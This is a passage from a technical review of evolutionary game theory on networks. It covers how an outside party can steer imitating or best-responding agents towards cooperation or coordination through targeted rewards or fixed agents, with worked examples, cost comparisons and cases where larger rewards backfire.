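An agent's payoff is u, j stands for any of i's neighbours who play B, and k stands for any B-player that j can see, including j itself. The outside party finds the j whose best-earning visible B-player earns the least, and pays i just enough to earn more than that B-player. On the line, agent 2 has only one neighbour who plays B, agent 3, and the best-earning B-player that agent 3 can see is agent 4, with a payoff of 2. The payment is therefore just over 2 − 1 = 1.

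Unlike copiers, best-responders consider only what they would earn themselves, so the money has to go to the agent who should switch. On the line, agent 3 has one neighbour playing each strategy, so it would earn 1 from either. Any reward makes it switch, and agents 4 and 5 then follow in the same way. Converting a line of best-responders therefore costs almost nothing, compared with just over 1 for a line of copiers.

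Best-responders can also adopt A when no one is playing it yet. If all five agents played B, a reward of just over 1 per game for playing A would make every best-responder switch, but no reward would make five copiers switch, because they would have no A-player to copy.

The order of payments matters because every conversion changes the payoffs around it and may set off others. The outside party could try every possible sequence of payments and choose the cheapest, but this is practical only in small networks. Cao (2023), in *Control of networked coordination games*, describes the exact problem as computationally complex. Riehl and colleagues instead propose a greedy algorithm, one that takes whichever step looks best at the time. They call it iterative potential-to-reward optimization, or IPRO:

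1. List the A-players who have a neighbour playing B, and calculate the payment that each would need.
2. For each of them, simulate the network until it settles, and record how far A spreads.
3. Pay the agent with the highest ratio of spread to cost.
4. Let the network settle, and repeat until everyone plays A.

The algorithm measures spread by a "potential" Φ. It counts each agent's A-playing neighbours and adds up the counts, so converting a well-connected agent raises Φ more than converting an isolated one. The full ratio is

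$$\frac{(\Delta\Phi)^{\alpha}}{r_i^{\beta}}$$

where α and β set how much weight spread and cost receive. In their tests, Riehl and colleagues set both to 1. Suppose a payment of 0.2 to one agent would raise Φ by 6, and a payment of 0.1 to another would raise it by 2. IPRO chooses the larger payment because it buys 30 units of spread per unit of money, compared with 20 for the smaller one.

A third version of the problem sets a fixed budget and asks how many agents the outside party can convert with it. The algorithm is the same, except that it considers only payments within the remaining budget and stops when there are none. The number of converts does not always grow in proportion to the budget. On the line, the only useful first payment costs just over 1, so the outside party converts no one with a budget of 0.9 but everyone with a budget of 1.1.

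### How much targeting saves

Riehl and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated networks. They placed agents at random in a square and linked those within a certain distance of each other. Each agent's payoff from a match was random but at least 1, and its payoff from a mismatch was a smaller random amount. All the networks therefore met the matching condition. The table gives the average incentive under each method of choosing the next agent to pay.

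| Agent to pay next | 20 agents, sparse to dense networks | Networks of different sizes | 20 agents, more or less varied payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.143 |
| Widest spread, whatever the cost | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Highest earner | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.121 |
| Most neighbours | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| Cheapest | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.119 |
| Best ratio of spread to cost (IPRO) | 0.064 | 0.046 | 0.117 |
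| Optimum, by exhaustive search | 0.063 | Not calculated | 0.116 |

In the 20-agent networks of varying density, random targeting cost about 37% more than the optimum, and IPRO less than 2% more. Several simpler methods came close to IPRO, and across networks of different sizes, paying the agent with the most neighbours did as well as IPRO. An outside party could therefore pick targets by their number of links and lose little in networks like these, although it would still need to know the payoffs to work out how much to pay. The worst method apart from random choice was to pursue the widest spread regardless of cost.

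The average incentive also fell sharply as networks became denser. Riehl and colleagues suggest that high earners have more influence in a dense network, where more agents can see them.

Targeted rewards cost far less than a uniform reward, but the saving shrank as the networks grew. Riehl and colleagues had found the opposite for best-responders, where targeting saved more in larger networks. They do not explain the difference, but it means an outside party can't use an estimate of the saving under one update rule to predict the saving under the other.

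Their companion paper, *Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks*, applies the same approach to agents that play best responses. Its targeting algorithm was also close to the optimum in coordination games, and the simulations suggest it can be effective in anti-coordination games such as snowdrift.

### Networks of copiers that never settle

Without the matching condition, a network may never settle if its agents copy successful neighbours. In one example, 50 agents all play the snowdrift game with one another, using the payoffs given earlier (R = 1, S = 0.2, T = 1.8, P = 0.01). Each agent sees what all the others earn and copies the best earner.

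| Cooperators | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Next switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4 | 14.81 | A defector starts to cooperate |
| 9 | 16.2 | 16.6 | A cooperator starts to defect |

The population goes back and forth between eight and nine cooperators forever. Best-responders would settle at ten, because nobody could then gain by switching. Each cooperator would earn 17, compared with 16.6 from defecting, and each defector would earn 18.39, compared with 17.8 from cooperating. But a copier who cooperates sees that defectors earn more and starts defecting too, even though this lowers its own earnings.

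Every agent in this example has the same payoffs, so the fluctuation does not come from differences between agents. *The lower convergence tendency of imitators compared to best responders* (Cao, Riehl and Ramazi, 2022) proves that copiers always settle if they all meet the matching condition. It also shows that large classes of networks containing agents who do not meet it never settle, even when all the agents are alike. Identical best-responders who update one at a time settle on every network, in any game with two strategies.

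Best-responders can also cycle if they want different things. Cao gives the example of two agents, one who wants to match the other and one who wants to differ. Whenever one is satisfied, the other has a reason to switch.

Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, investigated what causes fluctuations in populations where everyone plays with everyone and agents may have different payoffs. They found that a population always settles if its agents all have coordination payoffs or all have prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Endless fluctuation requires some agents with anti-coordination payoffs, who earn more by doing what others are not doing. Le and Ramazi (2021), in *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Best-Responders and Imitators*, list stock selection, resource allocation and crowd dispersal as examples of anti-coordination.

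In one of Fu and Ramazi's examples, 100 agents have a mixture of snowdrift and coordination payoffs. From the same starting state, the order in which agents update alone determines whether the population settles or fluctuates forever between 37 and 63 cooperators. An outside party could therefore learn little about the effect of a reward from a single simulated run. Fu and Ramazi also found that when agents' payoffs differ, almost every equilibrium in which both strategies survive is unstable, so an outside party that wanted a stable mixture could not rely on copying alone to maintain it.

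The fluctuations matter less in large populations. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, prove that fluctuations shrink as the population grows when everyone copies the best earner, as they do in the mixed populations described earlier, and again only if everyone plays with everyone. In simulations with six types of agent and 40 to 320 agents in total, the gap between the highest and lowest share of A-players narrowed with each increase in size. In the snowdrift example, the gap is one agent, which is 2% of a population of 50 but would be negligible in a population of a million.

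### Mixed populations

Real populations probably include both people who imitate successful acquaintances and people who work out for themselves what would benefit them. Sakhaei and colleagues extended the theory to such mixtures. They define an agent as coordinating if it switches only to a strategy that another agent has newly adopted. When there are two strategies, more A-players never drive a coordinating agent away from A, and likewise for B.

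A population of coordinating agents settles with probability 1 from any starting state if the agents update in random order. The proof constructs a sequence of turns that makes every such population of a given size settle, and a random order will eventually contain that sequence. For three agents, the sequence is 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1.

Agents that take turns in a fixed order may never settle on one strategy. Suppose three agents stand in a circle and each copies the next one, regardless of payoffs. They start with strategies A, B and A, and take turns in the order 1, 2, 3. After six turns they are back where they started, so they repeat the same six states forever.

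The theorem covers networks that mix copiers, best-responders and "rational imitators", who copy the best earner only if the switch would raise their own payoff. Its condition on payoffs is stricter than the one for copiers alone. A match on either strategy must give an agent at least as high a payoff as either kind of mismatch. This must hold for every agent, because a copier's decision depends on its neighbours' payoffs as well as its own.

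*Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) proves that these mixed networks also settle when the order is not random, provided the network is a line, a ring or a sparse tree. The general case remains open.

Mixed populations also have an advantage for an outside party. Even if everyone plays B, a single best-responder is enough to start a shift towards A, because a large enough reward makes it switch and gives its neighbours a highly paid A-player to copy.

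Researchers have found suitable potentials for IPRO only in networks made up entirely of copiers or entirely of best-responders. For mixed networks, Sakhaei and colleagues replace the potential with the number of agents who play A. The new algorithm pays whichever agent would add the most A-players for the money, with an adjustable weight on cost. In simulations, it came close to the optimum and did about as well as IPRO where both applied. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of agents, so ten times as many agents could take up to 1,000 times as long. Finding the optimum by exhaustive search was so slow that Sakhaei and colleagues limited it to networks of 15 agents.

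The theory does not extend easily to three strategies. In one example, a best-responder earns 15 for each neighbour it matches on strategy Y, 10 for each on B and 5 for each on R. Suppose two of its six neighbours play B, one plays Y and three play R. The agent would earn 20 from B and 15 from either of the others, so it plays B. If the three R-players then switch, one to B and two to Y, the agent would earn 30 from B but 45 from Y. It therefore leaves B even though one more neighbour now plays B. This cannot happen with only two strategies, because every neighbour who gives up one must take up the other.

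### What the outside party has to know

To calculate any of these rewards, the outside party has to know who plays with whom, what each agent earns from every pairing, and each agent's current strategy and update rule, but not the order in which agents will update. That is a lot to know about a group of people, though the operator of a simulated market or an online platform might know much of it.

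In an A-coordinating network, paying too much wastes money but never reduces the number of agents who end up playing A, whereas paying slightly too little can achieve nothing. On the line of copiers, for example, a payment of 0.99 to agent 2 changes no one's strategy. An outside party that is unsure of the payoffs therefore has a reason to pay somewhat more than it calculates is necessary.

A mistake about the update rule can be worse, because the outside party may offer money to the wrong agent. If it mistakes the five copiers for best-responders, it offers agent 3 a small reward for playing A. Agent 3 looks only at what others have earned, so it keeps playing B and never collects the reward. If the outside party mistakes five best-responders for copiers, it pays just over 1 to agent 2, who already plays A. Agent 3 ignores agent 2's higher earnings, so the payment is wasted.

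The guarantees also depend on agents following their rule without error. Under the Fermi rule, an agent sometimes copies a neighbour that earned less, so an A-player can go back to B as long as any of its neighbours still plays B. A reward then makes A more likely to spread, but the outside party can no longer calculate the exact amount that ensures it will.

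## Rewarding cooperators, and when more spending backfires

Under the Fermi rule, no reward can guarantee an outcome, but an outside party can sometimes calculate how much it must pay to reach a chosen probability of success. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (Han and Tran-Thanh, 2018) studies this problem for the prisoner's dilemma. An investor outside the game pays cooperators, aiming to secure a high level of cooperation for as little money as possible.

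### The smallest sufficient reward

In the simplest version, each of N agents plays the donation game with all the others, and its payoff is its average over those games. The outside party adds a reward θ to every cooperator's payoff in every round. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, give the smallest reward that secures a cooperation level w:

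$$\theta = \frac{\log\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)}{(N-1)\,\beta} - \delta$$

**The payoff gap δ** is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's, before any reward. A cooperator gives up c. It also has one fewer cooperator to play against than a defector does, because it can't play against itself, and this lowers its payoff by b/(N − 1) on average. So δ = −(c + b/(N − 1)), however many agents cooperate. Since δ is negative, subtracting it raises the reward.

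**The selection strength β** is 1/K in the Fermi rule given earlier, so a high β means little noise.

**The cooperation level w** is the share of time the population spends in full cooperation rather than full defection. Agents in this model very rarely switch strategy at random, so the population is almost always in one of these two states.

The formula follows from the Fermi rule. With the reward, a cooperator's advantage is δ + θ. In any mixed population, the chance of gaining a cooperator divided by the chance of losing one is e^(β(δ+θ)). A single cooperator needs N − 1 gains to take over, so cooperation takes over from defection e^(β(N−1)(δ+θ)) times as often as the reverse. Setting this ratio equal to w/(1 − w) and solving for θ gives the formula.

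With 50 agents, b = 4, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the gap δ is −(1 + 4/49), or about −1.08. For w = 0.9, the first term is log 9 divided by 4.9, or about 0.45, so the reward has to be about 0.45 + 1.08 = 1.53 per cooperator per round.

| Reward per cooperator | Share of time in full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1.08 | 50% |
| 1.53 | 90% |
| 2.02 | 99% |

Most of the 1.53 reward cancels the disadvantage of cooperating, and the remaining 0.45 compensates for the noise in copying. With β = 1, the compensation for noise shrinks to 0.04, so a reward of 1.13 is enough.

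The smallest sufficient reward does not always minimise total spending, which also depends on how long the outside party keeps paying. In *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) add up the payments from the moment one agent tries a new strategy until everyone plays the same strategy again. In the prisoner's dilemma with strong selection, this total rises, falls, then rises again as the reward increases.

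According to their formulas, if the 50 agents nearly always copy the better earner, a reward just below 1.08 costs about 55 in total because cooperators die out almost at once. At exactly 1.08, neither strategy has an advantage, so the population drifts between them for a long time and the outside party pays about 12,100. Just above 1.08, cooperators win quickly and the total drops to about 2,700. The pattern depends on the game. In the snowdrift game that Duong and colleagues simulated, the cost of rewards kept rising.

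### Paying along the border

When agents play only with their neighbours, the outside party can also choose where to pay. *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) compared two schemes on a square grid where each agent has four neighbours. The global scheme pays every cooperator while the total number of cooperators is below a threshold. The local scheme pays a cooperator only if few enough of its neighbours cooperate.

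The global scheme works only if the outside party keeps paying until almost everyone cooperates. The local scheme can reach that level at lower cost by paying only cooperators that have at least one defecting neighbour. Under copy-the-best, a cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate has no defector to copy, so it will not switch to defection at the next update.

These studies use the payoffs from Nowak and May's simulations, with the temptation T set to 1.8. A lone defector among cooperators then earns 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, while each cooperator beside it earns 3. If the outside party pays each of those four neighbours just over 4.2, the defector switches to cooperating, and nobody else needs to be paid.

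Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019) note in *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* that a larger reward per cooperator secures at least as much cooperation as a smaller one, both on a grid and where everyone plays with everyone. On networks with hubs, however, they found that a larger reward can secure less.

### How a reward can reduce cooperation

Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, extended that work. They simulated 5,000 agents on scale-free networks with an average of four neighbours each, using the same payoffs and the copy-the-best rule. Half the agents cooperated at the start. The outside party used one of three tests to decide whom to pay:

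- **Overall cooperation:** it pays every cooperator while the share of cooperators in the population is at or below a threshold.
- **Neighbourhood:** it pays a cooperator if the share of cooperators among its neighbours is at or below a threshold.
- **Degree:** it pays a cooperator that has enough neighbours, relative to the best-connected agent.

Hubs already support a good deal of cooperation on such networks without any payment, so a reward can reduce cooperation by much more than it can increase it. On networks with few triangles of mutual neighbours, small rewards to many cooperators often left fewer agents cooperating than no reward at all. In one typical case, the outside party paid 5 to every cooperator whenever cooperation was at 80% or less. In some runs everyone ended up cooperating, but in others cooperation rose and fell in cycles.

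A network of 24 agents is enough to reproduce the effect. A hub, H, is the only defector at the start. It has 12 neighbours:

- Ten are ordinary neighbours, whose only other link is to one of two outer agents. Each outer agent has five of them as its neighbours.
- Two are bridges to a second hub, G. Each bridge also has links to three of G's other neighbours. G has ten neighbours in all, including the bridges.

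All agents update at once under copy-the-best.

| Round | No reward | Reward of 5 to every cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H earns 21.6, and all its neighbours copy it | H earns 21.6, and all its neighbours copy it |
| 2 | The outer agents earn 0 and copy the ordinary neighbours, who earn 1.8 by defecting; the bridges copy G and cooperate | The outer agents earn 5, and the ordinary neighbours copy them; the bridges copy G and cooperate |
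| 3 | H earns 3.6 and copies the bridges, who earn 4 | Same as round 1 |
| 4 | H earns 2, and the ordinary neighbours, who earn 1.8, copy it | Same as round 2 |
| Later | 22 of the 24 agents cooperate permanently | The number of cooperators alternates between 23 and 11 |

Without the reward, the hub exploits its neighbours once and then has no cooperators left to exploit. Its income falls so low that cooperating looks better, so it switches, and most of its neighbours follow. The reward prevents this by keeping the two outer agents cooperating. The hub's neighbours copy them, the hub earns 21.6 from its neighbours again, and the neighbours go back to defecting. With the reward, an average of 17 agents cooperate instead of 22, and the outside party pays an average of 85 per round for as long as the reward continues.

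With a reward below 1.8, the outer agents defect anyway and the network settles as it would without one. Between 1.8 and 11.6, the network cycles. Above 11.6, G earns more than H even in H's best round, so the bridges keep cooperating, H copies them, and all 24 agents end up cooperating.

Cimpeanu and colleagues describe the same process in their much larger networks. The reward keeps cooperators alive inside clusters where defectors dominate, and these clusters then take over larger groups of cooperators. Defectors earn nothing from one another, so their gains don't last, but by the time those gains fade, the reward has preserved enough cooperators for the cycle to start again. Near-complete cooperation generally required very large individual payments, payments to almost every cooperator, or both.

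Cimpeanu and colleagues stopped the simulations after 75 rounds because spending was already too high for the scheme to be of interest. Some of the cycles would eventually have settled, so the results show that such rewards are a bad investment, but not that they reduce cooperation forever.

### What clustering and noise change

The other half of the simulations used scale-free networks with high clustering, meaning that an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. The modellers built these networks by attaching each new agent to both ends of an existing link, which forms a triangle. The low-clustering networks had a similar distribution of links but few triangles.

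Under copy-the-best, almost any scheme worked well on the highly clustered networks. Without payment, the outcome depended largely on whether the hubs happened to start as cooperators. A small reward to the few remaining cooperators was enough to start clusters that could resist defectors. The main risk was overspending. In the 2019 simulations, continuing to pay once more than half the agents cooperated increased the cost but produced almost no additional cooperation.

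The best cooperators to pay also depend on the network. On the grid, the cheapest approach was to pay cooperators with a single defecting neighbour. On scale-free networks, the cheapest local schemes had low or intermediate thresholds, so they paid cooperators that had more defecting neighbours and were closer to switching. When the network had few triangles, however, payments to these cooperators had to be larger and could still backfire.

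Paying only well-connected cooperators never reduced cooperation in the copy-the-best simulations, but a hub earns so much from its games that only a very large reward affects the outcome. Cimpeanu and colleagues had more success when they combined the two tests, using the neighbourhood test but leaving out the least connected agents. This cost less than either test alone and avoided the backfire, which suggests that small payments to the least connected agents had caused much of it.

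They then repeated the work with 2,000 agents that followed the Fermi rule with a little noise (K = 0.1). Rewards that were too small now reduced cooperation on highly clustered networks as well. The neighbourhood test produced both the best and the worst results, depending on the threshold and the size of the reward. Success was still cheaper on the clustered networks, where the most efficient schemes cost at least ten times less.

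An outside party that doesn't know the network therefore can't rely on the precaution that made sense in a coordination game, paying somewhat more than the calculated minimum. The extra payment is unsafe here unless it takes the reward past the whole range that backfires.

### Welfare as the target

All these studies treat cooperation as the goal and money as the constraint. An alternative is to maximise social welfare, the population's total payoff minus what the outside party spends. The 2025 paper by Nguyen and colleagues did this for 10,000 agents on a square grid, paying cooperators who had at least one defecting neighbour. Among rewards that got more than 90% of agents to cooperate, spending was lowest at about 2.6 per cooperator, but welfare was highest at about 3.0.

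The larger reward is better for welfare because these figures assume that every unit spent reaches a cooperator. Payments then move money from the outside party to agents without changing the total, so only the payoffs from the games affect welfare. An institution with a fixed budget would still care about the difference in spending.

The result changes if some of the money is lost before it reaches cooperators. Let a be the amount a cooperator receives for each unit spent. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) proved that, when everyone plays with everyone, the best reward is either zero or close to −δ/a, the amount that just cancels the cooperator's disadvantage. When the best reward isn't zero, it gets closer to −δ/a as selection gets stronger. In their example, 100 agents play with b = 2 and c = 1, and 80% of the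 money arrives. The best reward is zero under weak selection, but it jumps above zero once selection passes a critical strength and soon approaches 1.28.

If a is greater than 1, welfare grows without limit as the reward rises. The outside party then creates value just by handing out money, whether or not anyone changes strategy, so we can learn little about cooperation from this case.

For the 50 agents in the earlier example, with a = 1, the best reward under the welfare formula is about 1.65, slightly more than the 1.53 that secures 90% cooperation. Welfare is less than 1% higher at 1.65 than at 1.08, so the choice between them hardly matters.

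The formula's measure of welfare is also flawed, because it adds up payoffs only over the rounds in which both strategies are present. It leaves out rounds of full cooperation, when the agents earn most. A large reward that ends the contest quickly therefore scores badly, even if the population then cooperates for a long time. The grid simulations don't rely on this formula, so they are better evidence that the cheapest reward and the best one for welfare can differ.

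The 2026 paper also compares rewards with fines for defectors. If both are equally efficient, rewards produce at least as much welfare as fines for any given effect on payoffs, provided a is above a fairly low threshold (about 0.1 with 50 agents). A fine costs the outside party money and lowers the payoff of the agent it punishes. In most of the cases Nguyen and colleagues examined, the best fine was zero. To find an example where it wasn't, they used a benefit 25 times the cost.

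Agents can also reward or punish one another, which makes a subsidy for cooperators less useful. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) simulated a 100 × 100 grid with four strategies: plain cooperators, defectors, cooperators who gave up some of their own payoff to punish defectors, and cooperators who did so to reward other cooperators. The outside party could subsidise any of the three cooperating strategies.

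Subsidising plain cooperators did not increase cooperation. When punishing or rewarding lowered an agent's own payoff by 0.6 and changed the other agent's by 3, this subsidy even made cooperation decline faster. Plain cooperators leave enforcement to others, so helping them compete with punishers can weaken the defence against defectors. Subsidising punishers, alone or together with rewarders, preserved the most cooperation. Subsidising rewarders was better for welfare, because punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished agent. When punishing or rewarding changed the other agent's payoff by 1 or less, cooperation died out whichever group the outside party subsidised.

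### Rewards that change over time

A fixed reward stays the same no matter how many agents cooperate. This is harmless in the donation game, because a cooperator's disadvantage also stays the same. In other prisoner's dilemmas, that disadvantage changes as more agents cooperate, and the outside party may be able to save money by adjusting the reward.

Aurachman and Punzo (2026), in *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks*, worked out how. Their agents can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, and they belong to two networks. One network determines whom they play with, and the other determines whose behaviour influences them. For example, a firm may trade with one set of companies but take its ideas from another.

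In the main example, R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1.5. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating when the partner cooperates, and 1.5 more when the partner defects. A constant payment of 1.6 for cooperating exceeds both amounts, so cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, and the population moves towards full cooperation.

This constant payment is not the cheapest, however. Aurachman and Punzo measure cost as half the square of the payment, added up over time, which penalises large payments. When everyone plays with everyone and a share x of the population cooperates, the best payment is twice the current disadvantage of cooperating:

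$$u = 2\,\bigl(x + 1.5\,(1-x)\bigr)$$

The varying payment starts at 2.9 when 10% of agents cooperate and falls to 2.05 at 95%. It is always higher than the constant payment of 1.6, but it costs less in total because it is needed for a much shorter time. The constant payment leaves cooperators only slightly better off than defectors at first, so cooperation spreads very slowly. Solving the model's equation for a rise from 10% to 95% gives a total cost of about 12.5 for the varying payment and 20.6 for the constant one.

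Most of this saving comes from paying more, and very little from varying the payment. A constant payment of 2.5 would cost about 12.7, almost as little as the optimum. So in this example, an outside party that couldn't monitor the population would lose little if it chose a good constant payment.

On a network, the best payment also differs between agents, and one agent may receive a reward while another pays a penalty. Aurachman and Punzo simulated this with ten agents on several combinations of random, small-world and star networks, and all the agents ended up cooperating in each case. They compared costs only for the combination of a random network and a star, where their method was again cheaper than a constant payment of 1.6.

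These results don't show that adjusting payments would prevent the backfire on scale-free networks. The model averages an agent's payoffs over its neighbours, which removes a hub's earnings advantage. Its agents also change their behaviour gradually instead of switching all at once to the top earner's strategy. Both features remove steps that the cycle in the 24-agent network depends on. The outside party would also have to track every agent's level of cooperation and know both networks, which is more information than it needs to target rewards in a coordination game.

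## Fixing the behaviour of a few agents

An outside party can also steer copiers by fixing the behaviour of a few agents, without paying anyone. In *Towards control of evolutionary games on networks*, Riehl and Cao (2014) asked how few agents need to be fixed to bring every other agent to the desired strategy.

### The smallest set on simple networks

In *Towards Optimal Control of Evolutionary Games on Networks*, Riehl and Cao (2017) solved the problem exactly for stars and for complete networks, where every agent is linked to every other. In *Convergence Analysis and Strategy Control of Evolutionary Games with Imitation Rule*, Chen and Yu (2023) credit them with a solution for rings as well.

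The smallest set of agents to fix depends heavily on the game. Suppose each agent looks at one random neighbour at a time and copies it with some probability, but only if that neighbour had a higher payoff. All agents that are not fixed start with the opposite strategy to the fixed agents. In the donation game, b = 3 and c = 1. In the coordination game, the payoff is 2 for a match on A, 1 for a match on B and 0 for a mismatch. Comparing payoffs gives the smallest sets for networks of 30 agents.

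| Network | To reach cooperation (donation game) | To reach defection (donation game) | To reach A (coordination game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30 | 1 | 11 |
| Star | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Ring | 30 | 1 | 2 |

**Cooperation.** In a complete network, a defector always earns more than any cooperator, so it never copies one. The outside party would have to fix all 30 agents. The same is true on a ring, because a cooperator next to a defector has at most one cooperating neighbour and earns at most 3 − 2 = 1, while the defector earns at least 3.

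On a star, the outside party has to fix the hub, which gives up 29 to help its 29 neighbours. If the party also fixes 11 of those neighbours as cooperators, the hub earns 33 − 29 = 4. This is more than the 3 that each remaining neighbour earns by defecting, so the remaining neighbours begin to copy the hub.

**Defection.** One fixed defector is enough on all three networks, though on the star it has to be the hub.

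In the coordination game, two adjacent A-players on a ring earn 2 each and the B-players beside them earn 1, so A spreads in both directions. On a star, A-players at the hub and one neighbour are enough, because the hub earns 2 and the other neighbours earn nothing. In a complete network, 11 A-players are enough, because they earn 20 each and the 19 B-players earn 18.

### Why other networks are hard

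On an irregular network, the result depends on which agents the outside party fixes as well as how many. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 agents out of 100, and the outside party may have to work out how far the strategy spreads from each set. The general method that Riehl and Cao describe is practical only for small networks, so they also designed fast approximations. Their 2014 algorithm splits a large network into smaller ones, solves the problem on each and combines the results. In simulations, it found a nearly optimal set of agents in most cases.

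*Controlling a Social Network of Individuals With Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026) proved that a related problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Its agents exchange opinions with their neighbours and choose a best response to their neighbours' actions, rather than copying high earners. Because everyone in this model gains from agreeing with others, if fixing one set of agents works, fixing more agents along with them also works.

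The smallest set may also be large. In the simulations of best-responders in *Controlling network coordination games* (2019), the number of agents needed on random networks grew in proportion to network size.

### One defector or four cooperators

Chen and Yu studied a grid where each agent has four neighbours. The edges wrap round, so an agent at the right-hand edge is a neighbour of one at the left. All agents update at the same time. Each looks at one random neighbour and may copy it only if that neighbour earned more, which excludes the Fermi rule.

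The donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 (so R = 4, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 0) shows why defection is easier to spread.

| Fixed agents | Each fixed agent earns | Each agent beside them earns | Can the strategy spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defector among cooperators | 4T = 20 | 3R + S = 11 | Yes |
| One cooperator among defectors | 4S = −4 | T + 3P = 5 | No |
| A 2 × 2 block of cooperators among defectors | 2R + 2S = 6 | T + 3P = 5 | Yes |

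A lone defector exploits four cooperators, so it earns more than any of its neighbours. A lone cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to help four neighbours and gets nothing back. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member has two cooperating neighbours, while each defector beside the block has only one.

These payoffs explain the first step. To show where the grid ends up, Chen and Yu first prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, the grid always settles when no agents are fixed. If no cooperator ever earns the same as a defector beside it, the grid can settle only when everyone plays the same strategy, because wherever the two strategies meet, one agent earns more and the other may copy it. A fixed defector makes full cooperation impossible, so only full defection remains.

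A fixed cooperator makes full defection impossible, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will cooperate. The grid can also settle with every other agent defecting, because the fixed cooperator earns less than they do but can't switch.

Two or three fixed cooperators are still too few. Each member of an adjacent pair earns 5 − 4 = 1, while the defectors beside it earn 5. In a connected group of three, the middle agent has two cooperating neighbours and earns 6, so the defectors beside it may copy it. But each of these new cooperators has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, so nobody copies them, and cooperation never gets more than one step from the middle agent. Chen and Yu prove that fewer than four fixed cooperators fail in every prisoner's dilemma if the grid is at least 4 × 4 and all the other agents start as defectors.

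### The exact conditions

For a 2 × 2 block of fixed cooperators to bring the whole grid to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to satisfy

$$2R + 2S > T + 3P$$

The grid must be at least 5 × 5, and ties must be impossible, which means that none of the sums R + 3S, 2R + 2S and 3R + S may equal T + 3P or 2T + 2P. The other agents' starting strategies do not matter.

In the donation game, these conditions reduce to b/c > 4. If b = 3, c = 1 and everyone outside the block starts as a defector, each cooperator in the block earns 2 and the defectors beside it earn 3, so no agent changes its strategy. The result for one fixed defector needs only the condition on ties, so it holds for every b/c above 1 except 2 and 4.

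Chen and Yu prove similar results for some snowdrift games. A block of four fixed cooperators is enough if 2T + 2P > 2R + 2S > T + 3P > 4S and ties are again impossible. However, their proof that fewer than four are not enough covers only the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt where R + S > 2T, the outside party doesn't have to fix anyone if four cooperators form a square at the start. Each of them earns more than any defector could, so they never switch.

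The threshold b/c > 4 is the same as the weak-selection threshold for death-birth updating with four neighbours. But Chen and Yu's agents compare themselves with a neighbour, and under weak selection that kind of rule never favours cooperation. Cooperation can win here because the fixed cooperators never disappear, so it can spread again however often defectors take over the rest of the grid.

### How long it takes

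When b/c is above 4, one fixed defector takes the grid to full defection from any starting state, and four fixed cooperators in a block take it to full cooperation. Both results rely on the agents having unlimited time. The proofs construct a sequence of copying decisions that leads to the outcome and show that it always has some chance of happening, so it eventually does. After that, no agent has a neighbour with a different strategy to copy.

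The wait could be extremely long. On a 10 × 10 grid, the proof guarantees only about a 1 in 10^60 chance that all 100 agents look at the prescribed neighbours in a single round, and the sequence may take many rounds. Many other sequences lead to the same outcome, so the wait could be far shorter than this suggests. But Chen and Yu did not simulate grids with fixed agents, so their results do not show whether an outside party could rely on this method in practice.

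### When more fixed cooperators are worse

Fixing more cooperators can make full cooperation impossible. Suppose the outside party fixes 99 of the 100 agents on a grid as cooperators, and the last agent starts as a defector. That agent earns 20 from its four neighbours, more than any of them, so it defects forever. If only four agents were fixed, the defector's neighbours could copy it. Its earnings would fall once they defected, and it might eventually switch to cooperating.

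The reward that backfired on scale-free networks had a similar effect, because it kept supplying a defecting hub with cooperators to exploit. A large set of fixed agents may also fail when a smaller one would succeed, so an outside party can't find the smallest set that works by starting with a large one and removing agents until it fails.

Chen and Yu leave open whether their results extend to other networks, such as random and scale-free ones. The block of four depends on the geometry of the grid, where two neighbours of an agent often have another neighbour in common. This never happens on a tree, a network without loops. If the fixed cooperators form one connected group on a tree where everyone has four neighbours, each agent just outside the group is linked to only one fixed cooperator. If such an agent starts to cooperate, it earns R + 3S, which in a prisoner's dilemma is always less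 than the defectors beside it earn. Cooperation can't spread any further, however large the group is. Large random networks with few links per agent have few short loops, so a small group of fixed cooperators would probably face the same problem.

### Fixed cooperators in mixed populations

When every agent plays with every other agent, fixed cooperators have little effect on the others' behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma. Each one gives the same benefit to cooperators and defectors, so defectors keep their advantage. In the simulations in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019), replacing up to half of the population with fixed cooperators barely changed how the other agents played the prisoner's dilemma. In the hawk-dove game, which has the same order of payoffs as snowdrift, the other agents cooperated somewhat less as the number of fixed cooperators grew,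 because defectors exploited the fixed cooperators.

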